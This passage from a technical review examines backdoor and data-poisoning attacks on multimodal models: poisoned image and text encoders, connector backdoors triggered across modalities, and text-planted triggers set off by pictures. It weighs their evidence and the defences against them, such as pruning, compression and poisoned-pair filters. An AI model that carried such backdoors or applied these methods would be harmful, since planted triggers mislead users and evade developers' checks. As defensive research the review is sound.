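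When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded at most 4% of the time. The model's score for captioning COCO photographs also fell from 91.2 to 3.5, even without a trigger. On MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA encoder, the same method succeeded at least 99% of the time. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP has too little capacity to learn this backdoor and keep its normal function, while EVA has enough.

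The BadVision attack first computes one faint noise pattern that moves any picture's vectors towards those of the target, without changing the encoder. The pattern stays within the same limit on colour changes as Shadowcast's altered photographs. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder, which needs to change less because the vectors are already closer. In tests on CLIP, triggered pictures had an average similarity to the target of 0.85 with the full method and 0.66 without the noise computation.

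The fine-tuning objective again has three terms. One moves the encoder's output for triggered pictures towards the target, and another keeps its output for clean pictures the same. The third trains the encoder to respond to other noise patterns as the original encoder did, which helps the backdoor evade an encoder scanner. The attack used 5,000 photographs and took about eight hours.

BadVision succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 98% to 99% on MiniGPT-4, across five datasets. Liu and Zhang counted a caption as a success if it mentioned the main subject of the target picture. In one example, the user showed LLaVA a picture of cars waiting at a red light and asked whether it was safe to keep going. With the trigger present, LLaVA answered yes and described a tree-lined road.

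The table gives LLaVA-1.5's scores with the original encoder and with the altered one. POPE asks whether particular objects are in a picture.

| Test | Original encoder | Altered encoder, no trigger | Altered encoder, trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
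| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| POPE, three versions | 83.7 to 86.9 | 83.6 to 86.8 | 1.2 |

Without the trigger, the model's scores fell by 4 to 5 points on captions and barely changed on questions. Liu and Zhang report an average loss of 1.4 points, but these scores give an average of 1.8. Their main figure for the damage with the trigger is an average relative error of 77.6%, but the scores give roughly 86%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion.

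The 35% that remains on GQA and VQAv2 overstates how well the model can still use the images, because more than a third of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. The model got 54% of those right, about what guessing would give, and 15% of the open-ended questions.

The clearest evidence of inheritance comes from moving the altered encoder from LLaVA-7B to LLaVA-13B, which has a larger language model. The backdoor worked there 100% of the time with no further backdoor training. Attacks that poison the language model instead have to be repeated for each new one. Both LLaVA versions come from the same developers and have a similar design, so this result is weaker evidence about unrelated products.

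Multimodal models can also inherit faults from unpoisoned encoders. Jain and colleagues note that models that reuse an encoder inherit its weakness to adversarial examples. In Liu and Zhang's tests, a universal noise pattern made LLaVA with its original encoder mention the target in 10% to 53% of captions, depending on the dataset. The 53% rate, on VizWiz, may be inflated, because the same noise lowered the caption score by only 2.2 points. The score should have fallen much further if half the captions had described the wrong picture.

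### From a poisoned text encoder to a picture

Image generators reuse text encoders in much the same way. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder to convert the prompt into vectors, which guide a U-Net, the network that removes noise from the picture. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered only the system's text encoder.

They trained a copy of the encoder, $\widetilde{E}$, alongside the frozen original, $E$, by minimising

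$$\operatorname*{mean}_w\, d\big(E(w),\widetilde{E}(w)\big) + \beta\,\operatorname*{mean}_v\, d\big(E(y_t),\widetilde{E}(v\oplus t)\big)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between vectors, $w$ and $v$ are ordinary prompts, $t$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the attacker's hidden prompt. A prompt with the trigger therefore gets nearly the same vectors as the hidden prompt, and the U-Net draws the hidden prompt without any change to its own weights.

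One trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o". When a prompt for boats on a lake contained this letter, the model produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Other backdoors kept the requested subject but changed its style, for instance to black and white. Few users would type a Cyrillic letter into an English prompt, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert it through a malicious tool that offers to improve people's prompts.

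The method needs text but no pictures, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. An encoder with 32 backdoors still produced the intended pictures and lost little accuracy in image classification. Struppek and colleagues also put this encoder into an image search engine for LAION-5B, again changing nothing else. Queries with a trigger returned pictures close to the matching hidden prompt, so the same altered encoder affected two different applications.

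They argue that a success rate can't easily describe such changes to pictures, so they relied on similarity scores and examples. Their results therefore can't be compared with BadVision's 100% success rate. Sometimes parts of the original prompt remained in the picture, and some celebrities' appearance was hard to change. The generator's abilities also limit the attack. If its training data contained no violent pictures, for example, a hidden prompt for violence would probably fail.

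### A backdoor in the image generator itself

Replacing the poisoned text encoder with a clean one would remove the Rickrolling backdoor, but not one planted in the U-Net. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that leaves Stable Diffusion's text encoder unchanged and trains the U-Net to respond to the trigger, an invisible space character.

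One version adds a fixed patch to the corner of the generated picture. Its poisoned data pairs captions containing the trigger with pictures containing the patch. Other versions swap one object for another or change the style. To make the generator draw cats instead of dogs, Zhai and colleagues took 250 captioned pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They also used 250 unaltered captioned pictures of dogs to preserve the normal meaning of "dog".

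| Change to the generated picture | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Patch in the corner | 88.5% to 98.8% |
| One object replaced by another | 65.8% to 73.0% |
| Different style | 60.1% to 75.7% |

A standard measure of picture quality barely changed on prompts without the trigger. The object swap also extended to related words. With the trigger, a prompt for a puppy produced a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the training captions. This is probably partly because the unaltered text encoder gives related words similar vectors.

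The attacker controls the training, despite the paper's title. Every version of the attack adds a loss that keeps the U-Net's predictions for ordinary prompts close to those of a frozen copy of the original. The object and style versions also use the frozen copy's predictions as training targets, which an attacker can't supply by posting pictures online.

Zhai and colleagues tested the patch version with poisoned pairs and no added loss term. The backdoor still worked, but the patch was less accurate and ordinary pictures were of lower quality. Someone who could contribute to a developer's fine-tuning data might therefore plant a weaker form of the same backdoor.

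### When the backdoor does not carry over

A developer might fine-tune the encoder after downloading it. Liu and Zhang tested this by training BadVision's CLIP encoder for three passes on 30,000 pictures without the trigger. The attack's success rate fell only from 100% to about 94%. But this was one short training run, and training the encoder for longer, together with the language model, might weaken the attack more.

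After 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, a model backdoored with BadT2I still responded to the trigger by producing images with a patch that closely resembled the attacker's. Struppek and colleagues thought their backdoor had less need to survive fine-tuning, because applications usually use the text encoder unchanged.

Training a new classifier on a poisoned encoder offers little protection. Jia and colleagues varied the classifier's size, learning rate and length of training, and BadEncoder's success rate never fell below 94%. The misread photographs of trucks hindered the attack far more, but a defender can't count on the attacker choosing a picture that will be misread.

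A backdoor may also fail to transfer if the system uses different features from the ones the attacker altered. BadEncoder's failure on LLaVA doesn't clearly show this, because the altered CLIP encoder performed badly even without a trigger, so there was no working backdoor for the language model to inherit. A better test would build a vision-language model on the more detailed features of an encoder with a successful classification backdoor.

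The trigger can also disappear before the picture reaches the encoder. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that BadVision's faint noise may be destroyed when pictures are altered as they spread online, but they don't measure how often this happens. BadEncoder's white square would probably survive better, but it is easy to see.

### Could poisoned web data do the same?

BadEncoder, BadVision, the Rickrolling attack and BadT2I are all training-level attacks. Liu and Zhang tested whether poisoned pairs could give an attacker similar control over an encoder's detailed features. They applied Carlini and Terzis's method and BadCLIP to two CLIP encoders and measured how closely the vectors of triggered pictures matched those of a target picture. The average similarity rose by at most about 0.03, whereas BadVision raised it by 0.56 on LLaVA's larger CLIP encoder.

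They give two reasons. Contrastive training compares pictures with captions in a fairly small shared space that leaves out much of a picture's detail. Also, an attacker who only supplies picture-caption pairs can't choose the exact vectors the encoder will produce for pictures containing the trigger.

The test was somewhat unfair to the poisoning attacks, which are meant to associate a trigger with a label, not with every detail of one picture. The similarity scores can't rule out that a language model would call a patched dog a basketball, even if the encoder's vectors for the dog image are very different from those for a particular basketball photograph.

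There is some evidence that poisoned pairs can affect other systems. Carlini and Terzis fooled linear classifiers with targeted poisoning, and Yao and colleagues' evidence is a single CLIPDraw picture.

A developer who trains an encoder on poisoned instruction data could also unknowingly publish a backdoored encoder. But that encoder, like the one in *BackdoorVLM*, would have learned its behaviour with one language model, and a different language model might respond differently to the same vectors.

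## Can a backdoor planted through one modality be set off through another?

The backdoors that encoders pass on respond to a trigger in a single modality, such as a patch in a picture or an odd letter in a prompt. A developer who suspected a backdoor could filter that modality, but the filter would miss an attacker who triggered the same backdoor with a sound clip. Researchers have done something close to this by computing an altered input for each attack. Altered inputs can also manipulate unpoisoned models, so these experiments need a comparison with an unpoisoned model to show how much the poison contributes.

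### How a picture can stand in for a word

Suppose poisoned text has taught a vision-language model to answer "Stupid" whenever a question contains the word "OpenAI". In many open models, the language model receives that word only as a vector, $\tau$, in the same sequence as the picture's vectors. If the encoder $E$ and the connector $C$ turned a picture into vectors that included $\tau$, the model should react as though the user had typed the word. The attacker therefore looks for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ such that

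$$\tau \in C(E(x+\delta))$$

The example comes from *Under the Skin*, which also proves that a suitable picture exists if the encoder and connector have exact inverses. Real networks generally don't have them, so only an experiment can show whether a given model has such a picture.

The idea also depends on the model's design. Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention, which keeps the picture's vectors separate and lets the language model draw information from them while it processes the words. A copy of $\tau$ among the picture's vectors would then be where it never appeared during the poisoned training.

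### Why the modality gap gets in the way

Even in a shared embedding space, the modality gap keeps ordinary pictures, words and sounds apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it as the difference between the average picture vector and the average caption vector:

$$\vec{\Delta}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The gap was 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned COCO photographs. All the vectors have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart.

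The gap can survive training meant to bring matching pairs together because the contrastive loss only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP's final temperature is 0.01, so if the right caption has a similarity of 0.29 to the picture and a wrong one has 0.19, the right one gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. The loss is then close to zero, even though a similarity of 0.29 means the picture and its caption are still 73 degrees apart.

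Researchers disagree about where the modality gap starts. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained encoder puts its outputs into a narrow cone, and that each random starting point gives a different cone. The outputs of two encoders therefore start apart, and contrastive training keeps them apart. In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), a CLIP model trained under ideal data conditions started with no gap, yet after training, a simple linear classifier could tell picture vectors from caption vectors every time. The centres of the two sets of vectors were only 0.06 apart, so a small distance between centres doesn't mean the modalities have mixed. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes the gap to both starting conditions and training.

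Either way, a backdoor that responds to a small region among the picture vectors should stay inactive when a user submits an ordinary sound.

### Steering inputs in unpoisoned models

The gap describes where the vectors of ordinary inputs lie, but an attacker can alter an input to move its vector elsewhere. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, did this with AudioCLIP and ImageBind, two unpoisoned encoders that handle images, text and sound. They changed a picture or sound slightly, step by step, to bring its vector closer to that of an unrelated text.

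In ImageBind, an altered picture can be much closer to a false label than an unaltered picture is to its true one. Unaltered pictures and their true labels had an average similarity of 0.29. When Zhang and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, the altered pictures had a similarity of 0.57 to the attacker's text, and zero-shot classification gave the attacker's label 93% of the time. With changes of up to 16, the similarity was 0.96 and the attack always worked.

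Altered sounds also fooled ImageBind, even though its training included no pairs of sound and text. The similarity between unaltered sounds and text was only 0.11. Altered sounds reached 0.78 and were misclassified every time, except that the smallest changes tested worked only 13% of the time.

The altered inputs also misled systems built on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues altered pictures to bring their embeddings close to that of the text "A criminal with a gun", then asked PandaGPT, which uses ImageBind, what the pictures showed. About two thirds of its answers described something unsafe, compared with none of its answers about the original pictures.

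These tests used about 100 inputs each, and in most of them the attacker had the encoder's weights. However, images crafted using two public CLIP models fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and an early version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time, though not the finished version. With repeated queries, the attack fooled Amazon's closed Titan encoder on 42% of examples. An attacker can therefore make an input in one modality match a target in another without poisoning the model, and sometimes without seeing its weights.

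### One poisoned picture in the connector

The connector attack by Wang and colleagues combines this steering with poisoning. For example, a company might build an assistant from its own language model, ImageBind and a downloaded connector. An attacker who has poisoned the connector using pictures could later send the assistant an altered sound clip.

The attacker first chooses one sample, such as a photograph, and makes 49 variants by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it. The attacker then trains the connector to turn all 50 into vectors that make the language model write "This is a backdoor". The encoder and language model stay frozen. The training set also contains 450 clean samples, so the poisoning rate is 10%, although the whole set has only 500 examples. The loss has three parts:

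$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean vectors}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}}$$

The first part trains the connector on the planted response and normal captions. The second penalises changes to the vectors of clean inputs, and the third penalises moving the connector's weights far from their original values.

The variants turn a single point into a small region that reliably produces the planted response. With one photograph and no variants, the training loss was about 2.4 after 16 passes through the data, but with 50 variants it fell to about 0.008.

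Next, the attacker finds the centre of this region. If $z_1,\dots,z_N$ are the connector's outputs for the poisoned samples, with average $\bar z$ and average length $\bar r$, the centre is

$$c=\bar r\,\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

The rescaling is needed because averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result too short. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71.

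Finally, the attacker takes an input from another modality and alters it until the connector's output is close to $c$. This step requires only the public encoder and the attacker's own connector, not the company's language model. The attacker pairs the altered input with the prompt used during poisoning, so the attack is less practical if someone else writes the prompt.

### Success across pairs of modalities

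Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three systems. PandaGPT and NExT-GPT have similar connectors, but their developers fine-tuned the language model differently. ChatBridge's connector instead uses a separate set of learned query vectors for each modality. The table shows how often the output contained the whole planted sentence when the input changes were the largest tested.

| Model | Modality used to plant the backdoor | Altered image | Altered audio | Altered text vectors |
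| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PandaGPT | Audio | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| PandaGPT | Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| NExT-GPT | Audio | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| NExT-GPT | Text | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0% | 61.0% | not applicable |
| ChatBridge | Audio | 89.0% | 100.0% | not applicable |

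In ChatBridge, text reaches the language model without passing through the connector, so text could neither plant nor trigger this backdoor. The other pairs of modalities took up to 12,000 optimisation steps per input, compared with 500 in the other two systems.

These success rates depend on fairly large changes. The image results allow each colour value to change by up to 32. At Shadowcast's limit of 8, altered images set off PandaGPT's image backdoor 92.5% of the time, but its text backdoor only 14.5% of the time and its audio backdoor 1.5%. On NExT-GPT, the rates were 83%, 33% and 10%. The attack can therefore still work across the modality gap, but the attacker has to alter the input more visibly.

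Images worked least well on PandaGPT's audio backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the image-audio pair started furthest apart, and unaltered images had the lowest average similarity to the audio sample, at 0.19. But in their measurements, altered images ended up closer to the audio sample than altered sounds did to the text sample, and the sound-text pair succeeded 95% of the time. The initial distance therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless those measurements don't reflect the conditions of the main test.

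In a text test they describe as a diagnostic, Wang and colleagues changed the vectors that ImageBind produced for a text, not the words themselves. A changed vector may not correspond to any sentence, so the results do not show that a user could activate the backdoor by typing something. They also altered sounds as numerical features inside the system, so it is unclear whether an attacker could make a sound file with the same effect.

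The poisoned connectors never gave the planted response to unaltered inputs, and captioning scores hardly changed. But Wang and colleagues checked this only with inputs from the modality used to plant each backdoor, so they didn't try ordinary sounds on a connector with an image backdoor. The measured distances suggest that such sounds wouldn't set it off.

### What the poison adds

Wang and colleagues also optimised inputs against a clean PandaGPT connector to see how much optimisation alone could achieve. The table compares these results with those for the connector poisoned through images.

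| Input altered | Clean connector | Image-poisoned connector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| Audio | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Text vectors | 99.2% | 99.4% |

The poison produces a large gain, 18 percentage points, only for image inputs on an image backdoor, which involves no transfer between modalities. It adds less than one point for the two pairs that cross modalities, so steering alone can produce almost the same success rates for audio and text vectors.

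In the weakest PandaGPT pair, images set off the audio backdoor 74.5% of the time, less often than they produced the same sentence without a backdoor.

The poison does change how much access an attacker needs. The control attack assumes the attacker can get enough feedback from the complete model, including its language model, to improve each input step by step. With the backdoor, the attacker has a fixed target and can compute inputs offline. This matters if the company keeps its language model private or limits queries, but it matters less for PandaGPT, whose parts are all public.

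Wang and colleagues also tried to find a single change that would work on any input to the clean connector. It failed completely for images and audio but worked 97% of the time for text vectors. These results don't show that the backdoor is better, because their main attack computes a new change for every input.

A better-matched control would give both attackers the same access and also cover the audio and text backdoors. Without one, the experiment is good evidence that poisoning a connector makes cross-modal attacks more convenient, but weak evidence that it makes them more successful.

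### Repairing the connector or compressing the input

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the image backdoor by fine-tuning PandaGPT's connector on clean captioned photographs. After 20 passes, altered images still triggered it 81% of the time, and audio and text vectors did so more than 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried fine-pruning, which removes parts of the connector that look inactive or suspicious and can then retrain the rest. Pruning 30% left every attack success rate at 96% or higher. Pruning 40% cut the rates to 4% for images, 15% for audio and 25% for text vectors, but it also lowered the captioning score from 0.185 to 0.165. They present this as a clear loss of normal performance, though some developers might accept an 11% drop. Choosing how much to prune is the harder problem, because a developer who doesn't know how to activate the backdoor can't tell whether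 30% was enough.

Even a perfect repair would only restore a clean connector, and the control shows that an attacker with enough access can also steer inputs to a clean connector.

The other defences changed each image before it reached the encoder. The table shows how often the attacker's altered images succeeded, first when the attacker ignored the defence and then when the attacker accounted for it in computing the alterations.

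| Processing of the picture | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Moderate blur | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| 5 bits per colour value | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4 bits per colour value | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in clean models. JPEG compression cut their attack's success from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP, but success rose back to 88% and 94% when they designed the attack to account for compression. Compression is still worth using because it takes little compute and stops attackers who don't account for it, but a developer shouldn't treat a 0% result as proof of safety.

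A stronger defence may be to redraw each input several times with a generative model and combine the results. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Illusion* that this brought the success rate of such illusions on ImageBind close to zero. The defence would need to withstand an attacker who optimises inputs through the redrawing step, as Zhang and colleagues did with JPEG compression.

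### From a text backdoor to a picture

In *Under the Skin*, researchers fine-tuned publicly available vision-language models on text prompts alone. They trained the models to refuse, insult the user, comply with harmful requests or misjudge the sentiment of a sentence when a trigger was present, and used four kinds of trigger for each behaviour. The training set consisted of clean prompts and their poisoned versions, so about half of it was poisoned.

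Most of their tests of transfer don't alter any pixels. They take a blank picture, replace some of the vectors it produces with the trigger's vector, and leave the question free of triggers. This shows whether the language model reacts to a text trigger among the picture's vectors, but not whether a real picture can produce the trigger's vector. The table gives the range of refusal rates across the four triggers for a black picture.

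| Model | Black picture, unchanged | With trigger vectors inserted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL-3 (2B) | 12% to 28% | 75% to 97% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral (7B) | 4% to 13% | 14% to 52% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 4% to 9% | 3% to 20% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 2% to 10% | 2% to 10% |

The lack of effect on Llama fits the argument about cross-attention. But the two LLaVA models do mix words and picture vectors in one sequence, and transfer was much weaker on them than on InternVL, so a shared sequence makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it.

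The paper's headline improvement of up to 330% is a relative score, which divides the increase caused by the altered picture by the increase caused by the text trigger. The score can be high simply because the text trigger is weak. For example, one text trigger made Gemma 3 (4B) produce insults only 34% of the time alongside a black picture, compared with 2% without the trigger. A picture that always produced insults would score about 3, or 300%.

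The researchers also searched for actual altered photographs that would set off the backdoor, trying 100 photographs on each of eight poisoned models. They succeeded with every photograph on LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (13B), with 83% and 48% on two small InternVL models, and with 4% on each of two others. On the remaining three models, they found none within the limit of 500 steps. The LLaVA result is less impressive than it looks, because that model refused about a third of its training prompts even when shown a black picture with no trigger.

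They compared this search with a more compute-intensive one that optimises against the whole model's output. Both searches ran on poisoned models, so the comparison doesn't show what an attacker could do without the backdoor. Given the results on PandaGPT's clean connector, the claim most needs a comparison with attacks on unpoisoned models.

### Spread without steering

If poisoning one modality could change how a model responds to ordinary inputs in another, an attacker would not need to compute special inputs, and users could trigger the fault by accident. There is less evidence for this, and some of it comes from results that researchers collected for other purposes.

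*Characterizing Cross-Contamination on Multitask Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether poisoning one task affects others. It tests backdoors and label flipping (giving training examples wrong labels) on text, image and video tasks, using the models OFA, Llama 3.2 Vision and a Qwen2 vision model. The poison spread to unrelated tasks while overall performance held up, and attacks reached success rates above 99% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

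That figure describes what an attack can achieve, not the typical result. Adjusting how the model chooses its output words changed success rates by more than 70%, and more training did not always increase the spread. Spread between tasks also doesn't prove spread between modalities, because two tasks can share a modality, as captioning and answering questions about pictures do.

The supplementary results of *Under the Skin* include the most direct test of text-only poison. Before trying any altered pictures, the researchers measured how often each planted behaviour appeared without its trigger, first with no picture and then with a plain black one. These are the ranges for insults across the four triggers.

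| Model | No picture, no trigger | Black picture, no trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 1% to 4% | 35% to 78% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1% to 3% | 30% to 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna (7B) | 0% to 4% | 1% to 3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 1% to 3% | 2% to 6% |

On Qwen and Gemma, a blank picture was often enough to bring out behaviour that the attacker had planted through text alone. One likely reason is that the clean training examples contained only text, so they taught the model to behave normally on text without the trigger but not what to do when a picture was present. On Llama, by contrast, text containing the trigger produced the planted insults at least 99% of the time without a picture, but only 3% to 29% of the time with one.

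Something similar happened with ordinary photographs and the request "Describe the image." The researchers excluded 26 of 208 poisoned configurations from this test, some because the output was empty or not in English, and others because the planted behaviour appeared every time without a trigger. They treated these as outliers, which makes sense for measuring the effect of a trigger. But the configurations that always showed the planted behaviour are among the most interesting results for learning whether text poison spreads to pictures, and the researchers don't report how many there were.

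These results call for caution because the poisoning rate was far higher than an outsider could expect to reach in a real dataset, and the comparison did not include copies of the models trained only on the clean prompts. Narrow fine-tuning on text might make any model give some odd answers to a blank picture, though it is harder to see why a clean model would start insulting its users.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) covers the opposite direction, from harmful training data with images to behaviour on text. The harmful training made the model's answers worse in text-only tests, but much less so than in tests with pictures. Even a small share of harmful data had a substantial effect. This is a general decline in safety rather than a backdoor, but it suggests that developers who test a multimodal model only with text could miss much of the damage.

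For sound, there appears to be no published test, as of October 2026, of whether text-only poisoned training changes a model's answers.

### How far to trust each kind of transfer

There is strong evidence that an attacker can steer an input from one modality to a target in another. Two teams have done it on several models, including clean ones. Whether a backdoor makes such attacks succeed more often is much less certain, because the only direct control experiment covers one model and shows almost no gain across modalities. A poisoned connector does let the attacker prepare inputs without the victim's language model, which is the better reason to worry about it.

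An altered picture can set off a text backdoor in some models, but the search for such pictures worked for a large share of photographs on only three of the eight models, and for few or none on the other five. The result for blank pictures may matter more in practice because the attacker needs no skill, but it is also the least controlled. Researchers could test it properly without much difficulty by poisoning a small share of a model's text data, training a second copy on the same data without the poison, and asking both copies about the same ordinary photographs and sounds.

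## Can poisoned pairs be found before or during training?

If a developer removes the poisoned pairs before training, the model never learns the backdoor, so no input in any modality can trigger it. Checksums can't detect pairs that an attacker poisoned before the dataset was released, so a filter has to examine the pairs themselves. It can look for captions that don't match their images, pairs with unusual neighbours in embedding space, or pairs that behave oddly during training. Data filters don't protect against a tampered encoder or connector.

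### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 300 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 95% of the poisoned pairs and 1% of the clean ones. If the filter removes every pair it flags, it removes 285 poisoned pairs and 29,997 clean ones. About 99% of the removed pairs are harmless, and 15 poisoned pairs remain.

Losing 1% of the clean data is a minor drawback. The danger from the 15 remaining poisoned pairs depends on the attack. Fifteen could be enough to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph, but Carlini and Terzis used 300 for their patch backdoor. An attacker who expects the filter could submit 6,000 poisoned pairs, and about 300 would get through.

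Reviewers could check the flagged pairs and restore the harmless ones. At ten seconds per pair, this would take about 84 hours here, but over 11,000 hours for a dataset of 400 million pairs. Reviewers might also restore any clean-label poison.

### Captions that don't fit their pictures

The simplest filter computes the similarity between each picture and its caption with a public copy of CLIP and discards the worst matches. In Li and colleagues' tests of TraceGuard, such a filter caught 97% of the poison in a patch attack and all of it in a targeted attack, while discarding about 5% of the clean pairs. It caught none of Shadowcast's altered photographs and only 8% of CBV's, as expected with clean-label poison.

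*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a vision-language model for a more detailed check. The method generates questions about the picture, has the model answer them, and evaluates whether the answers agree with the label or caption. For a photograph of a dog captioned as a basketball game, a useful question might be whether anyone is holding a ball.

In Li and colleagues' tests, VDC caught 98% of the patch poison but wrongly removed 31% of the clean pairs, or about 930,000 pairs in the 3-million-pair example. Web captions often mention things a picture doesn't show, which may explain some of these false alarms. VDC caught only 14% of Shadowcast's poison and 8% of CBV's. Li and colleagues say MFBD, a 2026 method from another group, relies on the same kind of mismatch between picture and text, but they didn't test it.

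A better judge may not solve the problem. In text-only experiments, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* that their poison still worked after a language model that knew the exact attack and its target had removed every example it judged suspicious. The poison also worked when a model had reworded every response.

### Pictures with sparse neighbourhoods

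Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ignore whether the caption fits and measure how isolated each picture's vector is. Their detector works as follows:

1. Train a CLIP model on the whole untrusted dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Take the vector of one picture, $q$, and draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs for comparison.
3. Among the batch's picture and caption vectors, find the 16 nearest to $q$, and record the distance to the 16th, $d(q)$.
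4. Find the same distance, $d(o)$, for each of those neighbours $o$.
5. Average the ratios between the picture's distance and its neighbours' distances:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{o}\frac{d(q)}{d(o)}$$

A score near 1 means the picture's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. If the picture's distance is 0.9 and every neighbour's is 0.6, the score is 1.5, and the picture is a likely outlier. The developer removes the pairs with the highest scores.

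The detector works because poisoned pairs are rare. Pictures with the same trigger have similar vectors and form a tight cluster far from everything else, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains on average only 0.2 poisoned ones. The nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture are therefore almost always distant clean pairs. When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10%, the detector did little better than chance until they increased the number of neighbours from 16 to 256.

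The table shows how many clean pairs the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs. The two columns are for different image encoders in the CLIP model from step 1.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.06% | 5.7% |
| Patch | 0.25% | 22.9% |
| Three triggers with several targets | 4.4% | 56.1% |
| Patch on pictures whose captions already name the target | 11.2% | 79.1% |

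With ResNet-50, removing 95% of the patch poison in the 3-million-pair example would also remove about 7,500 clean pairs. For the attack in the last row, it would remove about 337,000. The results are much worse with ViT-B/16, a transformer, but Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any encoder on what remains.

Scoring the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs whose links still worked took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. The first step, training the CLIP model, took about another 100 GPU-hours. The developer then has to train again on the filtered data, so the total computation is closer to that of a second training run.

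Huang and colleagues could discard a tenth of the dataset with little loss of accuracy, partly because many of the outliers were useless. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. They also found 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with an identical caption, which may have created an unintended backdoor. A pattern computed from the cakes made their own model give the cake caption for 92% of test pictures, and a similar pattern worked 99% of the time on a public model. Patterns computed for a great white shark worked 45% of the time on their model and 13% on the public one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the search for the cake pattern started from a cake picture, while the shark searches started from random values.

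To test an attacker who knows about the detector, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss that was meant to make poisoned pictures look less isolated. Detection instead improved slightly. But this attacker controlled the training, and anyone who controls the training can skip the filter. The test is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can only alter pictures before posting them.

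### TraceGuard

Li and colleagues argue that attackers can disguise any single pair, but that a small set of poisoned pairs must push the model in a common direction to have any effect. Those pairs should therefore share a feature, such as a phrase or an unusual link between two concepts. TraceGuard searches the whole dataset for such patterns using a fixed public copy of CLIP, so the developer doesn't have to train a model first.

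It computes six features for every pair:

- how well the caption matches the captions of the ten most similar pictures
- how well the picture matches the pictures belonging to the ten most similar captions
- whether moving from a pair to its picture neighbours and then to their caption neighbours leads to the same pairs as moving in the opposite order
- how much similarity drops when the same neighbours are compared in the other modality
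- how often the most common short phrase in the caption occurs in the dataset
- how much better the caption would fit those of similar pictures if one phrase were deleted.

The first of these, for instance, is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j} t_i\cdot t_j$$

where $t_i$ is the vector of pair $i$'s caption and $j$ runs over the ten pairs with the most similar pictures. Shadowcast's altered photograph of a fuel light should score low if it also fools the filter's encoder. Its nearest pictures would then show engine lights, with captions about engines, while its own caption is about fuel.

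Clean but unusual pairs can also have extreme values, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each pair in the top 10%. It picks the ranking whose top pairs also do well in the others and decides where to cut it. For each candidate fraction $p$ of the dataset, it calculates the contrast $c$, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among cuts with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one with the largest value of

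$$p\,(c-2)$$

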